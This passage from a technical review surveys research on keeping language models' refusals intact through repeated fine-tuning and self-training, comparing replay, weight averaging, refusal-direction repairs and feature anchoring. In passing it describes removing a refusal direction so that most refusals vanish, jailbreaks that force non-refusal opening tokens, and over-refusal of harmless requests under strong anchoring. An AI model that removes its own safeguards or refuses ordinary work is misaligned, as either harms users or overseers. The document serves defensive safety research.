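
x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If refusals depend on this direction, removing it should make most of them disappear. The table uses the same three orders as before.

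| Training | Mistral: similarity to original | Mistral: ASR | Llama: similarity to original | Llama: ASR | Llama: refusals lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Supplied answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% | 54% |

Similarity did not predict safety. In both models, training with supplied answers turned the direction furthest and produced the lowest ASR. On Mistral, unprotected training turned it almost as far but produced the highest ASR. A monitor based on similarity would have flagged the safest Mistral model and passed the distilled one, which still fulfilled nearly half of the harmful requests.

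The removal test suggests that training on supplied answers changed how Llama refuses. Removing the direction eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model but only 6% in the model trained on supplied answers. Refusal may have spread over several directions, or it may depend on a single direction that is easier to find at another layer. The researchers examined only one layer in each model, so they could not distinguish these possibilities. Their results show that this measurement alone cannot replace safety tests, though other internal measurements might.

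### When the model writes its own replay examples

A model in a self-training loop could also write its own safety examples. Fang, Zhou and Chen (*GR-SAP*, 2026) had each model write safety-related requests and answer them, then mixed these examples into ordinary fine-tuning as 10% of the data. They trained four models on five tasks, in separate runs rather than in sequence.

Replaying the raw self-written examples lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average share of harmful answers only slightly, from 6.28% without replay to 5.91%. As with distillation, the examples reproduced the model's own faults. For instance, a model wrote a request for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel and then complied with it, which the researchers treat as a failure. Removing answers that a separate safety classifier flagged lowered the share to 4.99%, while rewriting them as safe answers lowered it to 0.58%.

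The rewritten examples seem valuable because they cover requests near the edge of what the model refuses. Fang and colleagues also increased their share to as much as half of the safety data where they had enough, although usually less than 10% of the model's answers were unsafe. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on difficult cases more often. Fang and colleagues report harmful answers and task accuracy but not over-refusal, which was the main drawback of supplied answers in the three-task experiments.

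Safety examples from external sources did not always work better than those the model wrote itself. Replay with the BeaverTails data set raised Llama's share of harmful answers to 31.6%, which Fang and colleagues attribute to low-quality or noisy examples. For OLMo2, the only model whose developers had published its original safety data, self-written examples worked about as well as the originals (0.50% and 0.60% harmful answers, respectively).

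They also show how far self-written data can differ from the original safety data:

KL(original ‖ self-written) = KL(requests) + average KL(answers)

The first term compares the two sets of requests, and the second compares the answers to the original requests. Fang and colleagues argue that the second term is small because the model has already learned from the original answers. That is reasonable for a newly released model but less so after several rounds of self-training. If the latest model writes the replay examples, every refusal it has lost can widen the gap between its answers and the original ones, and the next model will train on those answers. Keeping the first model's examples avoids this, as does checking each new set with a classifier whose weights never change.

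More replay can make a model less safe. When Fang and colleagues trained Llama on school mathematics and raised the share of examples Llama had written itself from 10% to 30%, its rate of harmful answers on one test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suggest the extra examples added noise.

The timing of replay may matter as well as the amount. Hickok (2025), in *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay*, used few stored examples while an image classifier learned a new task, then added a short phase of training on stored examples alone. This method reached the same performance with up to 55% fewer replay samples. A self-improvement loop could end each round with a similar phase using stored examples of refusals, or run one only when a safety test finds a decline, but Hickok measured only how well the classifier recognised images.

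## Averaging weights with an earlier checkpoint

To recover safety behaviour after training, a developer can average the model's new weights with those of a checkpoint, a saved earlier version of the model. Unlike replay, which adds safety examples to training, this leaves the training unchanged and needs no stored refusals. It takes very little computation, but how much safety it recovers depends on which checkpoint the developer chooses.

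Averaging recent checkpoints mainly smooths out noise at the end of training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports several such averages from the end of pre-training, including blends that gave the final checkpoint 80% or 90% of the weight. The model's developers did not consider merging a decisive source of extra capability. Averages like these would do little to restore refusals that the model has lost, because recent checkpoints have had almost the same training. If refusals faded several rounds ago, every checkpoint in the average lacks them.

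Interpolation averages the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the earlier aligned model it came from, which still refuses harmful requests. Other repairs instead add a correction to the fine-tuned weights, such as a stored direction associated with refusing.

### Interpolation after one fine-tuning step

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, combined the two models as

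θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λθ_tuned

where λ lies between 0 and 1. This keeps a share λ of every change that fine-tuning made. With λ = 0.5, a weight that rose from 1.0 to 1.4 goes back to 1.2, whereas MagMax would keep the larger of two changes whole.

They fine-tuned each of three instruction-tuned models separately on four harmless tasks, using three random seeds per task. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AdvBench and HEx-PHI contain 520 and 330 harmful requests, respectively. The original model's attack success rates (ASRs) on them were 0% and 1.2%. The medical and tool-use scores measure how closely answers resemble reference answers.

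| Task | Skill: tuned | Skill: merged | AdvBench: tuned | AdvBench: merged | HEx-PHI: tuned | HEx-PHI: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 67.8% | 69.2% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Medical advice | 0.571 | 0.574 | 30.1% | 0.3% | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Code | 74.2% | 75.3% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Tool use | 0.899 | 0.927 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

Merging removed most of the damage on medical advice without any loss of skill, but the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI remained two to five times its original level. Results for the other two models were less striking. Qwen2.5-7B's ASR on HEx-PHI was 9.1% originally and 17.9% after reasoning training, and merging lowered it to 12.3%. Gemma-2-2B had lost little safety before merging.

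Averaging the two sets of weights equally could recover much more than half of the lost safety. As a toy example, suppose a model complies with 0.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 30% afterwards, and the log-odds of complying change evenly along the line between the two sets of weights. The averaged model would comply with about 2%. The skill learned in fine-tuning might survive because the updates were larger than the tasks required. Farn and colleagues had already cut training short after noticing that the models performed better at an earlier stage.

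The choice of λ strongly affects safety. Farn and colleagues also tried spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. On the medical task, it left Llama's ASR on HEx-PHI at 24.3%, compared with 4.1% for the straight line. The two models' weights are so similar that the arc and the line almost coincide, so the gap probably comes from different values of λ. Farn and colleagues selected λ by task performance alone, and a developer who did the same in each round of self-improvement could easily pick an unsafe mixture.

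The earlier model must also be safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged the weights of two instruction-tuned models with those of the base models they were tuned from. The averaged models' safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell to about the base models' level.

### Repairs that choose a direction

Interpolation shrinks every part of an update equally, including the parts that carry the new skill. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, look for a change that makes harmful answers less likely and barely affects useful ones. Their update is

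Δθ = H⁻¹∇L_harm

where L_harm is the model's error on examples of harmful content, which the method tries to increase. H describes how sharply the error on useful data curves in each direction. If two directions raise L_harm equally fast but one has 100 times the curvature, the update moves only a hundredth as far along it. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses a similar idea but scores each weight separately, while this method can take account of weights that act together.

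Unlike interpolation, the method requires harmful and harmless examples. Bach and colleagues tested it on models fine-tuned for one epoch on Dolly. Fine-tuning had raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of harmful answers to 382 AdvBench requests from 1.4% to 25.5%, and the repair lowered it to 3.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 0% to 24.7% with fine-tuning and fell to 1.5% after the repair. The repair slightly raised the error on Dolly in all three models they tested, so it undid a little of the fine-tuning.

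Some researchers argue that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour elsewhere in the weights without erasing it. Their main evidence is that the errors on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning correlate at 0.77 to 0.995. But a correlation is unaffected by any shift that applies equally to all examples. If fine-tuning made every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, the correlation would be perfect even though the model refused less often.

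Two further tests suggest how the repair might fare in a later round. When the researchers made Llama-3.1-8B start its answers with four non-refusal tokens, it gave harmful answers 78.4% of the time before the repair and 63.0% after, compared with 47.4% for the original model. Its refusals therefore still depended heavily on the opening tokens, which later fine-tuning can easily change. In the second test, the researchers shifted Qwen's weights in random directions, and the repaired model stayed safe over a wider range than the unrepaired one. That is mildly encouraging, but training doesn't move weights at random, so the result may not carry over to later rounds.

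### Can one stored correction repair every update?

A developer would find it convenient to compute a safety correction once and add it to the weights after every round. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a correction exists, using adapters, which are LoRA updates that people share separately from the model. For each of eight professional fields, they trained one adapter on the field's data and another on the same data plus safety examples. The difference between the two is the correction that would have made the first adapter safe.

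On Qwen2.5-7B, corrections from different fields had an average cosine similarity of 0.028, while an adapter and its own safe version had a similarity of 0.207. Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no single fixed direction can repair every adapter, though they do not rule out a correction that combines several directions.

The low similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) found nearly perpendicular updates even between training runs that started from the same model and differed only in prompt order. Two corrections can therefore point in unrelated directions and still have much the same effect. The practical results are stronger evidence. In one comparison, Safe LoRA, which relies on a fixed projection, lowered the average attack success rate only from 71.4% to 53.7%.

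Arazzi and colleagues' own method, neural weight translation, lowered it to 10.5%. It trains a network on pairs of unsafe and safe adapters so that the network can compute a different correction for each new adapter, using only that adapter's weights. One part of the network makes small changes that preserve expertise, another makes large changes that favour safety, and a third sets how much of each to use for every weight matrix.

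Across seven models, the method cut the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13% and kept about 88% of the adapters' knowledge, measured mainly by how closely answers matched those given before the repair. It was much less effective on 14 adapters downloaded from a public site, where the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. The main experiments used base models without instruction tuning, so the method was adding refusals that the models had never had. Arazzi and colleagues repaired each adapter only once, whereas in a loop that merges every update into the model, the network would have to handle updates to a model that keeps changing.

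### Adding a refusal direction to the weights

Corrections to the weights may differ from one update to the next while the internal activity that accompanies refusing stays similar. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, use this in a method called SPECTRA. They compute the aligned model's refusal direction r much as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did for their removal test, then change selected weight matrices W of the fine-tuned model:

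W′ = W + α r rᵀΠW

Here α sets the strength, and Π keeps only the part of the matrix's output that is most active on harmful prompts. For an output h, the result is

h′ = h + α(rᵀΠh) r

SPECTRA does the reverse of the removal test by strengthening whatever signal is already present along r. Because Π and W come from the fine-tuned model, the weight change differs between models even when r is the same. The method can therefore work despite Arazzi and colleagues' finding.

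Chhabra and colleagues tested five publicly available models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The largest improvement was in a finance version of Gemma-2-9B, whose ASR fell from 21% to 0% on plain harmful requests and from 71.8% to 7.0% on harmful requests about finance. The three Llama-2 models already refused every plain request, but they improved on other tests. For example, the law model's ASR on harmful legal requests fell from 17.0% to 6.5%.

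The refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary instructions changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. This is a lenient test of over-refusal, because few ordinary instructions resemble harmful requests. The researchers tuned α and the subspace size for each model, so a self-improvement loop might need new settings in every round.

Chhabra and colleagues compared two refusal directions on the medical Llama-2 model, one from the aligned model and one measured again after fine-tuning, using a simpler version of the method without Π. An automated jailbreak attack succeeded 4% of the time with the original direction, 25% with the new one, and 31% without any repair. On this evidence from one model, a developer would do better to store the direction from the first safe model than to measure it again each round.

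Repeating the repair could also make over-refusal build up. If r has length 1 and lies within the part that Π keeps, each application multiplies the refusal signal by 1 + α. Ten applications at α = 0.015, a value used in that comparison, would strengthen the signal by 16% even if training had done no damage in between. It would therefore be safer to apply the repair only when a test finds a decline.

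### Averaging with the original or the previous round

Suppose that every self-training round moves the weights by the same amount u in the same direction, and that the developer then averages the result equally with an earlier model. Let dₜ be the distance from the original model after t rounds. If the earlier model is the one that started the round, then

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + u/2, so dₜ = tu/2

If it is always the original model, then

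dₜ₊₁ = (dₜ + u)/2, so dₜ = u(1 − 2⁻ᵗ)

| Rounds | No averaging | Average with previous round | Average with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | 0.5u | 0.5u |
| 2 | 2u | u | 0.75u |
| 5 | 5u | 2.5u | 0.97u |
| 10 | 10u | 5u | just under u |

Suppose each round of training moves the weights a distance u in the same direction. Averaging the new weights equally with those from the previous round halves the drift per round, but the drift continues. Averaging them equally with the original weights instead limits the total drift to u. Without averaging in each round, the mean of the four most recent models after round ten would still be 8.5u from the original.

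The cap also limits new learning. A skill that requires moving the weights by 3u in this direction would stay out of reach, however many rounds the loop ran. A developer can raise the cap, which is λu/(1 − λ), by giving the new weights a larger share λ. With λ = 0.9 the cap is 9u, which permits more learning but also more erosion of safety behaviour.

Real updates would vary in size, because a model pulled back towards its starting point has more to relearn. If each round trained the model to a target at distance D from the original, averaging with the original would return it to D/2 every time. Averaging with the model from the previous round would bring it to 97% of D after five rounds, so any protection would be temporary.

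### What happened when researchers averaged in every round

WARP is a method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the answers. Ramé and colleagues ran it for five rounds on Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model. In each round they trained two copies of the current model separately, combined the copies by spherical interpolation, and then moved the starting weights 30% of the way towards the combination:

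θ_next = 0.7 θ_start + 0.3 θ_combined

If each round's newly trained weights get a 30% share in an average with the weights from the start of that round, five updates of size u in the same direction would move the model 1.5u from the original. Averaging with the original weights instead, at the same 30% share, would keep the model within about 0.43u of them, however many rounds are run.

WARP's second moving reference is a running average of each copy's own weights, which takes in 1% of the current weights at every training step. A KL penalty keeps the copy close to this average. The starting weights make up less than 1% of the average after 500 steps, and the first round lasted 9,000. Ramé and colleagues chose a moving reference because an equally strong penalty towards the original model soon stopped the reward from rising. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also uses a moving average as its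 reference, while *GTR-Turbo* (2025) merges all earlier checkpoints into a teacher for the next update.

WARP's preference scores against three Mistral models improved until the third round and then stalled. The third-round model also solved 66.8% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 55.6% for Google's own release. These results show that a model can still learn when its weights are repeatedly averaged. Whether averaging preserves safety remains open, because the main results cover reward, KL divergence, preferences and skills, but not refusals.

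Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, use averaging to build the reference model for three rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO). In ordinary repeated DPO, each round's result becomes the reference for the next. On Llama-3.2-3B, this ordinary method did best in the second round and got worse in the third. Fu and Xue instead merge all the models so far, learning how much weight to give each one from preference data, and report better results. They trained on helpfulness data and scored the models by how often a judge preferred their answers. Weighting models this way could favour one that has become more helpful but less safe.

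*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of starting points. The experiments used four rounds of RLHF on Pythia-410M, a very small language model. Each round began from the original model, the latest model, or an average of the latest model and the one that had started the previous round. A much larger reward model scored the results in place of human judges.

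Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. Models that continued from the latest version learned to exploit flaws in the smaller reward model used for training, and could not recover. Averaging generally gave steady improvement, but it did not fix the worst runs or match the results of restarting. Averaged models also began later rounds with a high KL divergence from the original, because drift had accumulated. Wolf and colleagues note that restarting limits how much a model can gain from continued training.

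All three sets of experiments measured general answer quality, not refusals, so they provide no direct evidence about safety over many rounds. The longest lasted five rounds. The studies of interpolation and weight repair did measure refusals, but each repaired a model only once.

Restarting can preserve some of what the loop has learned. In Wolf and colleagues' best version, the language model started afresh, but the preference data from every round accumulated and produced a better reward model. A self-training loop could likewise keep its problems and answers and retrain the original model on all of them. That would stop damage from building up in the weights, but the data could still pass it on to the retrained model. When Shao and colleagues trained a fresh copy of a coding model on answers from self-play, it lost more safety than the model that had gone through self-play.

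## Holding safety-related directions and features in place during training

A developer can find the parts of a model that refusals depend on and limit how much they change during training, whereas weight averaging repairs the model afterwards. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) limits changes to directions in the weights over a series of ordinary fine-tuning tasks. Liu and colleagues limit changes to internal features in Circuit-Anchored Evolution (CAE), which they tested inside self-improvement algorithms.

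### How SafeAnchor works

SafeAnchor trains LoRA matrices for each new domain. Before training starts, it computes the Fisher information of the LoRA parameters on 500 safety examples, as a full matrix for each layer:

F = average of ∇log p(y | x) ∇log p(y | x)ᵀ

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps only one number per weight from this matrix. The full matrix also records how weights act together, and its leading eigenvectors are the combinations of weights to which the answers are most sensitive. SafeAnchor keeps enough eigenvectors to cover 90% of the total sensitivity, which took about eight per layer in layers with as many as 131,072 LoRA parameters. If a refusal depended on the sum of 1,000 weights, as in the earlier EWC example, SafeAnchor could protect the sum while letting individual weights change in ways that cancel out.

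During training, SafeAnchor removes the part of each gradient g that lies along the stored directions V:

g′ = g − VVᵀg

If the gradient g is (3, 1) and the only safety direction is (0, 1), SafeAnchor trains with (3, 0). A-GEM would change this gradient only if it made refusals worse, while SafeAnchor blocks movement either way along the safety direction. In layers that matter less for safety, SafeAnchor puts back some of what it removed so that the model can learn more easily. A KL penalty also keeps the model's answers to the safety examples close to those it gave before training on the current domain.

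After the model trains on each domain, Llama Guard scores its answers to 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. If the refusal rate is below 95% of its original level, the model trains for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and domain data. SafeAnchor then measures the sensitive directions again and merges them with the old ones before the next domain.

### Results over three and five domains

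Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on medical questions, legal reasoning and code, in that order. They used 5,000 examples and three epochs for each domain, and repeated every run with five seeds. SafeGrad, one of the methods they compared, removes the part of a gradient that conflicts with safety training. The safety score combines three tests, and higher is better.

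| Method | Llama-2: safety | Llama-2: domain skill | Mistral: safety | Mistral: domain skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 | 88.7 | 40.5 |
| No protection | 43.6 | 62.7 | 39.2 | 65.3 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 60.4 |
| 10% safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 63.1 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 82.6 | 63.8 |

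Most of SafeAnchor's benefit comes from the projection. With strict projection alone, Llama-2 scored 79.6 for safety and 58.3 for domain skill. Relaxing the projection in less sensitive layers raised both scores, to 82.4 and 60.8. The safety gain is odd, because relaxing the projection lets training move the weights further along the protected directions. The KL penalty and replay together added less than three points.

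EWC gained fewer than ten points on either model, which fits its weak results after a single fine-tuning step. But the test may not have been fair, because Guo and colleagues recalculated EWC's importance scores in each domain and describe it as a way of protecting earlier tasks. If the scores came from the medical and legal data, EWC would have protected medical and legal skills, and it would have protected refusals only where they depended on the same weights. The comparison therefore does not show how EWC would perform over several domains with importance scores measured on refusals.

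In a longer test, the researchers added finance and science.

| Llama-2 safety score | Original | Medical | Legal | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Without protection, the safety loss per domain grew from 13 points to 18, then shrank to 8 as less safety remained to lose. In the three-task replay experiments, the losses had shrunk from the start. SafeAnchor greatly slows the erosion but does not stop it. It lost about two points per domain with no sign of levelling off, and if that continued, its safety score would be about 52 after twenty domains.

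### Problems with the safety score

The score is the average of three percentages:

safety = [refusals + truthfulness + (100 − bias)] / 3

Guo and colleagues measure refusals with HarmBench, truthfulness with TruthfulQA, and bias with BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. They publish only the average of the three scores, so we cannot tell how much of any change came from refusals.

Llama-2's starting average of 91.4 looks too high. Even if the model refused every harmful request and showed no bias, it would need 74.2% on TruthfulQA to reach that average. Qwen3-8B, a much newer model, began at 67.8% on the TruthfulQA questions in Sahoo and colleagues' experiments. The two teams may have scored answers differently, so this comparison does not prove an error.

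The fall without protection is also surprisingly large. Losing every refusal could lower the average by at most 33 points, but the average fell by 48. The truthfulness and bias results must therefore have worsened by a combined total of at least 43 points, which is a very large change for training on harmless professional data.

Guo and colleagues also describe the monitoring inconsistently. They define the replay threshold as 95% of the original refusal rate but calculate it from the composite, which gives 86.8. They report that replay brought every run that fell below the threshold back above it, but SafeAnchor's average final composite was 85.2, so the monitor cannot have been measuring the composite.

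The clearest evidence about refusals comes from a separate test, in which an automated attack added text to 100 harmful requests to try to make the model comply. Llama-2 refused 78.4% of them after training with SafeAnchor, 54.6% with SafeGrad, 36.4% with EWC and 31.2% without protection. The attack used 20 optimisation steps instead of the usual 500, which made it weaker, but the ranking supports the claim that SafeAnchor preserves refusals better than the other methods. Guo and colleagues do not report over-refusal.

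### Does safety have its own directions?

SafeAnchor depends on being able to block changes to safety without blocking too much else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* that a simple projection cannot do this. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on mathematics data in which 20% of the examples were harmful, then removed the part of each update that lay along the main directions of the models' original alignment training. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Compared with removing random directions, removing these reduced accuracy more but did not reduce harmfulness more.

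SafeAnchor's strict projection had a much better trade-off, losing 4.4 points of domain skill while gaining 36 points in the safety score. This may be partly because Ponkshe and colleagues cut directions out of a finished update, whereas SafeAnchor blocks them at every step, so the model may be able to learn the skill another way during training. The two teams also chose their directions differently. Alignment training teaches a model to be helpful as well as safe, so its largest changes are not necessarily specific to refusals.

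*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that protecting combinations of weights works better than protecting individual weights. The researchers fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B once and tested it with plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The average attack score, where lower is safer, was 53.8 without protection. Freezing the 10% of individual weights most important for safety lowered it to 34.0, and freezing 50% lowered it to 18.4. The researchers also rewrote each weight matrix in coordinates based on the model's activity on safety examples. Freezing 10% of these new coordinates, which are combinations of the original weights, lowered the score to 14.7.

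### How Circuit-Anchored Evolution chooses and protects features

CAE protects the model's internal activity and leaves the weights free to move. It uses transcoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a long list of features, most of them inactive for any given text. Liu and colleagues score each feature by its contribution to a refusal:

score = [∂ log p(refusal) / ∂f] × f

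where f is the feature's activity. If the activity is 2 and each extra unit raises the log-probability of refusing by 0.5, the score is 1. They calculated these scores on 1,429 harmful prompts from three data sets and kept the features that scored highly on all three. The resulting set, which they call the safety circuit, contained between 1.2% and 1.8% of all features, depending on the model.

To test whether these features affect refusals, they changed the features' activity while a small Llama model responded to 520 other harmful requests from AdvBench. Setting the activity to zero lowered the refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, and multiplying the activity by ten raised the rate to 99.4%. Changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. The chosen features therefore influence refusals, but the model still refused almost half of the requests without them, so refusal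 must also depend on something outside the set.

During self-improvement, CAE compares the activity of these features with their activity in the original model on 64 reference prompts at each step. Training then maximises

task reward − λ × anchor loss

The anchor loss is the KL divergence between the original and current activity, summed over the chosen features. A feature's activity is a single number, not a probability distribution, so some conversion is necessary. One version that Liu and colleagues give treats the activity as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width σ. The loss for a feature that moves from f₀ to f is then

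(f − f₀)² / 2σ²

With σ = 1, a feature that drops from 2.0 to 1.6 adds 0.08 to the penalty. Like EWC, this penalty pulls values back toward their earlier levels, but it acts on features instead of weights.

### How much refusal self-improvement removed

Liu and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They used Absolute Zero, the self-play system described earlier, and EVOL-RL, which uses reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that the model generates. Each run lasted 500 steps with 32 examples per step.

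Without protection, the refusal rate on AdvBench requests fell by roughly 25 percentage points with both algorithms. Under EVOL-RL, it fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

An unprotected run of 5,000 steps is among the best available tests of the compounding argument. At the end, Gemma-2-2B still refused 61.2% of the requests. If it had kept losing the same proportion of its refusals every 500 steps as it did in the first 500, it would have refused only about 7%. The loss therefore slowed sharply, though the comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues do not name the algorithm used in the 5,000-step run. They note that this kind of training usually converges at around 500 steps, so the model may have lost few refusals later because it was learning little.

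Other measurements of self-play show much smaller changes. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with Absolute Zero for 130 to 400 steps. The average attack success rate (ASR) on three benchmarks rose by 8.5 points for the smallest model and by 2.9 and 1.9 points for two larger coding models, but fell by 1.2 points for a general model. It also fell for two base models trained with R-Zero, another self-play system. The results may differ partly because Liu and colleagues count refusals while Shi and colleagues count harmful answers, and some answers are neither. Even so, these results make it hard to accept Liu and colleagues' view that a large loss of safety is inherent in unprotected self-improvement.

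### Results with anchoring

With CAE, refusal rates stayed above 95% for all three models and both algorithms, and the models' reasoning improved about as much as it did without CAE. The table shows two more tests.

| Test | Refusals, unprotected | Refusals, CAE | Capability, unprotected | Capability, CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.85% | 98.47% | 64.72% | 64.58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.24% | 95.81% | 45.82% | 45.37% |

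The 5,000-step result is the strongest in this part of the literature, because each step is a small self-training round and the protection still held at the end. However, the unprotected figures for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B are identical to two decimal places, which could be chance or a copying error.

The strength of the anchoring, λ, is also unclear. Liu and colleagues give it as 0.1 in the main comparison but say elsewhere that they used 0.8. The higher value is more plausible, because when they varied λ on the Llama model, refusals reached only about 90% at 0.5.

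The difference matters because over-refusal rises sharply when λ is too high. Liu and colleagues say only that at λ = 0.8 the model refused fewer than 18% of 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. A rate close to 18% would be a serious problem, since Alpaca consists of ordinary instructions. Liu and colleagues do not give the original model's rate, so we cannot tell how much of the over-refusal came from anchoring.

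### Adding a safety reward to self-play

Liu and colleagues compared CAE with a more direct approach, in which a reward model called Beaver-Cost penalises unsafe answers during self-improvement. With Beaver-Cost, refusals declined less than with no protection but more than with CAE, and the models also gained less capability. This approach is slower than measuring a few features because the reward model has to process every generated answer.

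The safety reward may have been at a disadvantage because a model that writes and solves only reasoning problems gives almost no harmful answers, so the reward has little to correct. CAE can use its reference prompts to measure the safety features directly. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) avoids the shortage of harmful answers by including harmful requests in training, with one model playing both attacker and defender. It bases both roles' rewards on an outside judge's safety score from 1 to 5.

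Shi and colleagues use written feedback instead of a reward. A separate 30-billion-parameter model reviews the problems, reasoning and answers, and the software adds a summary of the faults to the trained model's instructions for later steps. Compared with unsupervised self-play, this lowered the average ASR of the four Absolute Zero models by 0.6 to 4.9 points, while a fixed set of safety instructions lowered it by 0.1 to 1.4 points. The feedback therefore helped, but the improvement was small for most models.

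### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that if the anchor loss is at most ε, then the average probability of refusing harmful requests changes by at most

C√ε

The proof starts from Pinsker's inequality, which states that two distributions with a small KL divergence assign similar probabilities to every event. It then assumes that the probability of refusing varies smoothly with the activity of the chosen features, and concludes that small changes in the features can cause only small changes in refusals.

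The result is conditional, so it does not show that training will keep the anchor loss small. Liu and colleagues also do not calculate C. If ε were 0.01 and C were 1, the refusal rate could change by at most ten percentage points, but if C were 10, the theorem would place no limit on the change.

The middle step is the weakest. Liu and colleagues say their theorem does not require the circuit to control refusals, but in the proof they treat the refusal probability as a function of the circuit's features. Their experiment shows that refusals depend only partly on those features, because the Llama model still refused 48.7% of requests with them switched off. Training could therefore change the rest of the model's refusal behaviour while the anchor loss stayed at zero.

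The proof also uses the overall distribution of feature activity to bound changes on individual prompts, which is not valid in general. If a harmful prompt and a harmless one exchanged their feature activity, the overall distribution would stay the same, but the model might comply with the first and refuse the second. The training loss compares activity prompt by prompt, so it would penalise such an exchange on the reference prompts. The theorem suggests why anchoring might work, but the evidence that it does comes from the refusal tests.

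### Fixed and updated references

CAE chooses its features once and always compares them with the original model, while SafeAnchor updates both its safety directions and the model used in its KL penalty after every domain.

Updating the directions during training helps preserve safety. Llama-2's final safety score was 85.2 when Guo and colleagues updated the directions and 80.1 when they kept the original ones throughout. The sensitive directions changed during training, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82 between the first set and the last.

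Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of why old directions stop being enough. If training starts with gradient g, the weights after a short time t have moved by approximately

−t g + (t²/2) (∇g) g

Even if g has no component along the safety directions, the second term can, because the gradient changes as the weights move. The distance moved along those directions can then grow with t², and the damage with the square of that distance, t⁴, in which case doubling the length of a short training run would cause sixteen times the damage.

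This calculation describes training that starts in a safe direction and then continues without correction. SafeAnchor projects every gradient, which in principle also removes the second term along the stored directions. It can't prevent other directions from becoming important, so it has to measure again which directions are important. The stored directions may not be perfectly protected, because the optimiser, AdamW, scales each parameter's step separately. A gradient of (4, −3) is perpendicular to the direction (3, 4), but if AdamW turns it into a step of (1, −1), the step is no longer perpendicular.

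When Springer and colleagues trained all the weights, an update's overlap with the sensitive directions generally separated harmful from harmless data sets. With LoRA, which SafeAnchor uses, the overlap was not clearly related to harm. They did not test repeated projection.

Updating the reference model in the KL penalty is harder to justify, because each domain's small loss becomes part of the next domain's target. Averaging with the previous round's weights lets drift accumulate in the same way. SafeAnchor's steady decline of two points per domain is consistent with this, though the experiments do not isolate the cause. A developer could keep updating the directions while always comparing answers with those of the original model, but Guo and colleagues did not test this.

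Penalising movement away from a fixed reference can restrict learning if the penalty is too strong. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) penalised changes in how strongly each training example activates the original model's refusal direction. A moderate penalty reduced the loss of safety without hurting the new skills, but one ten times stronger reduced what the model learned. The direction moved most in the first epoch, so they applied a strong penalty early and then returned to ordinary fine-tuning. This worked better than a constant penalty. With repeated self-improvement, however, each new round might bring another period of rapid change.

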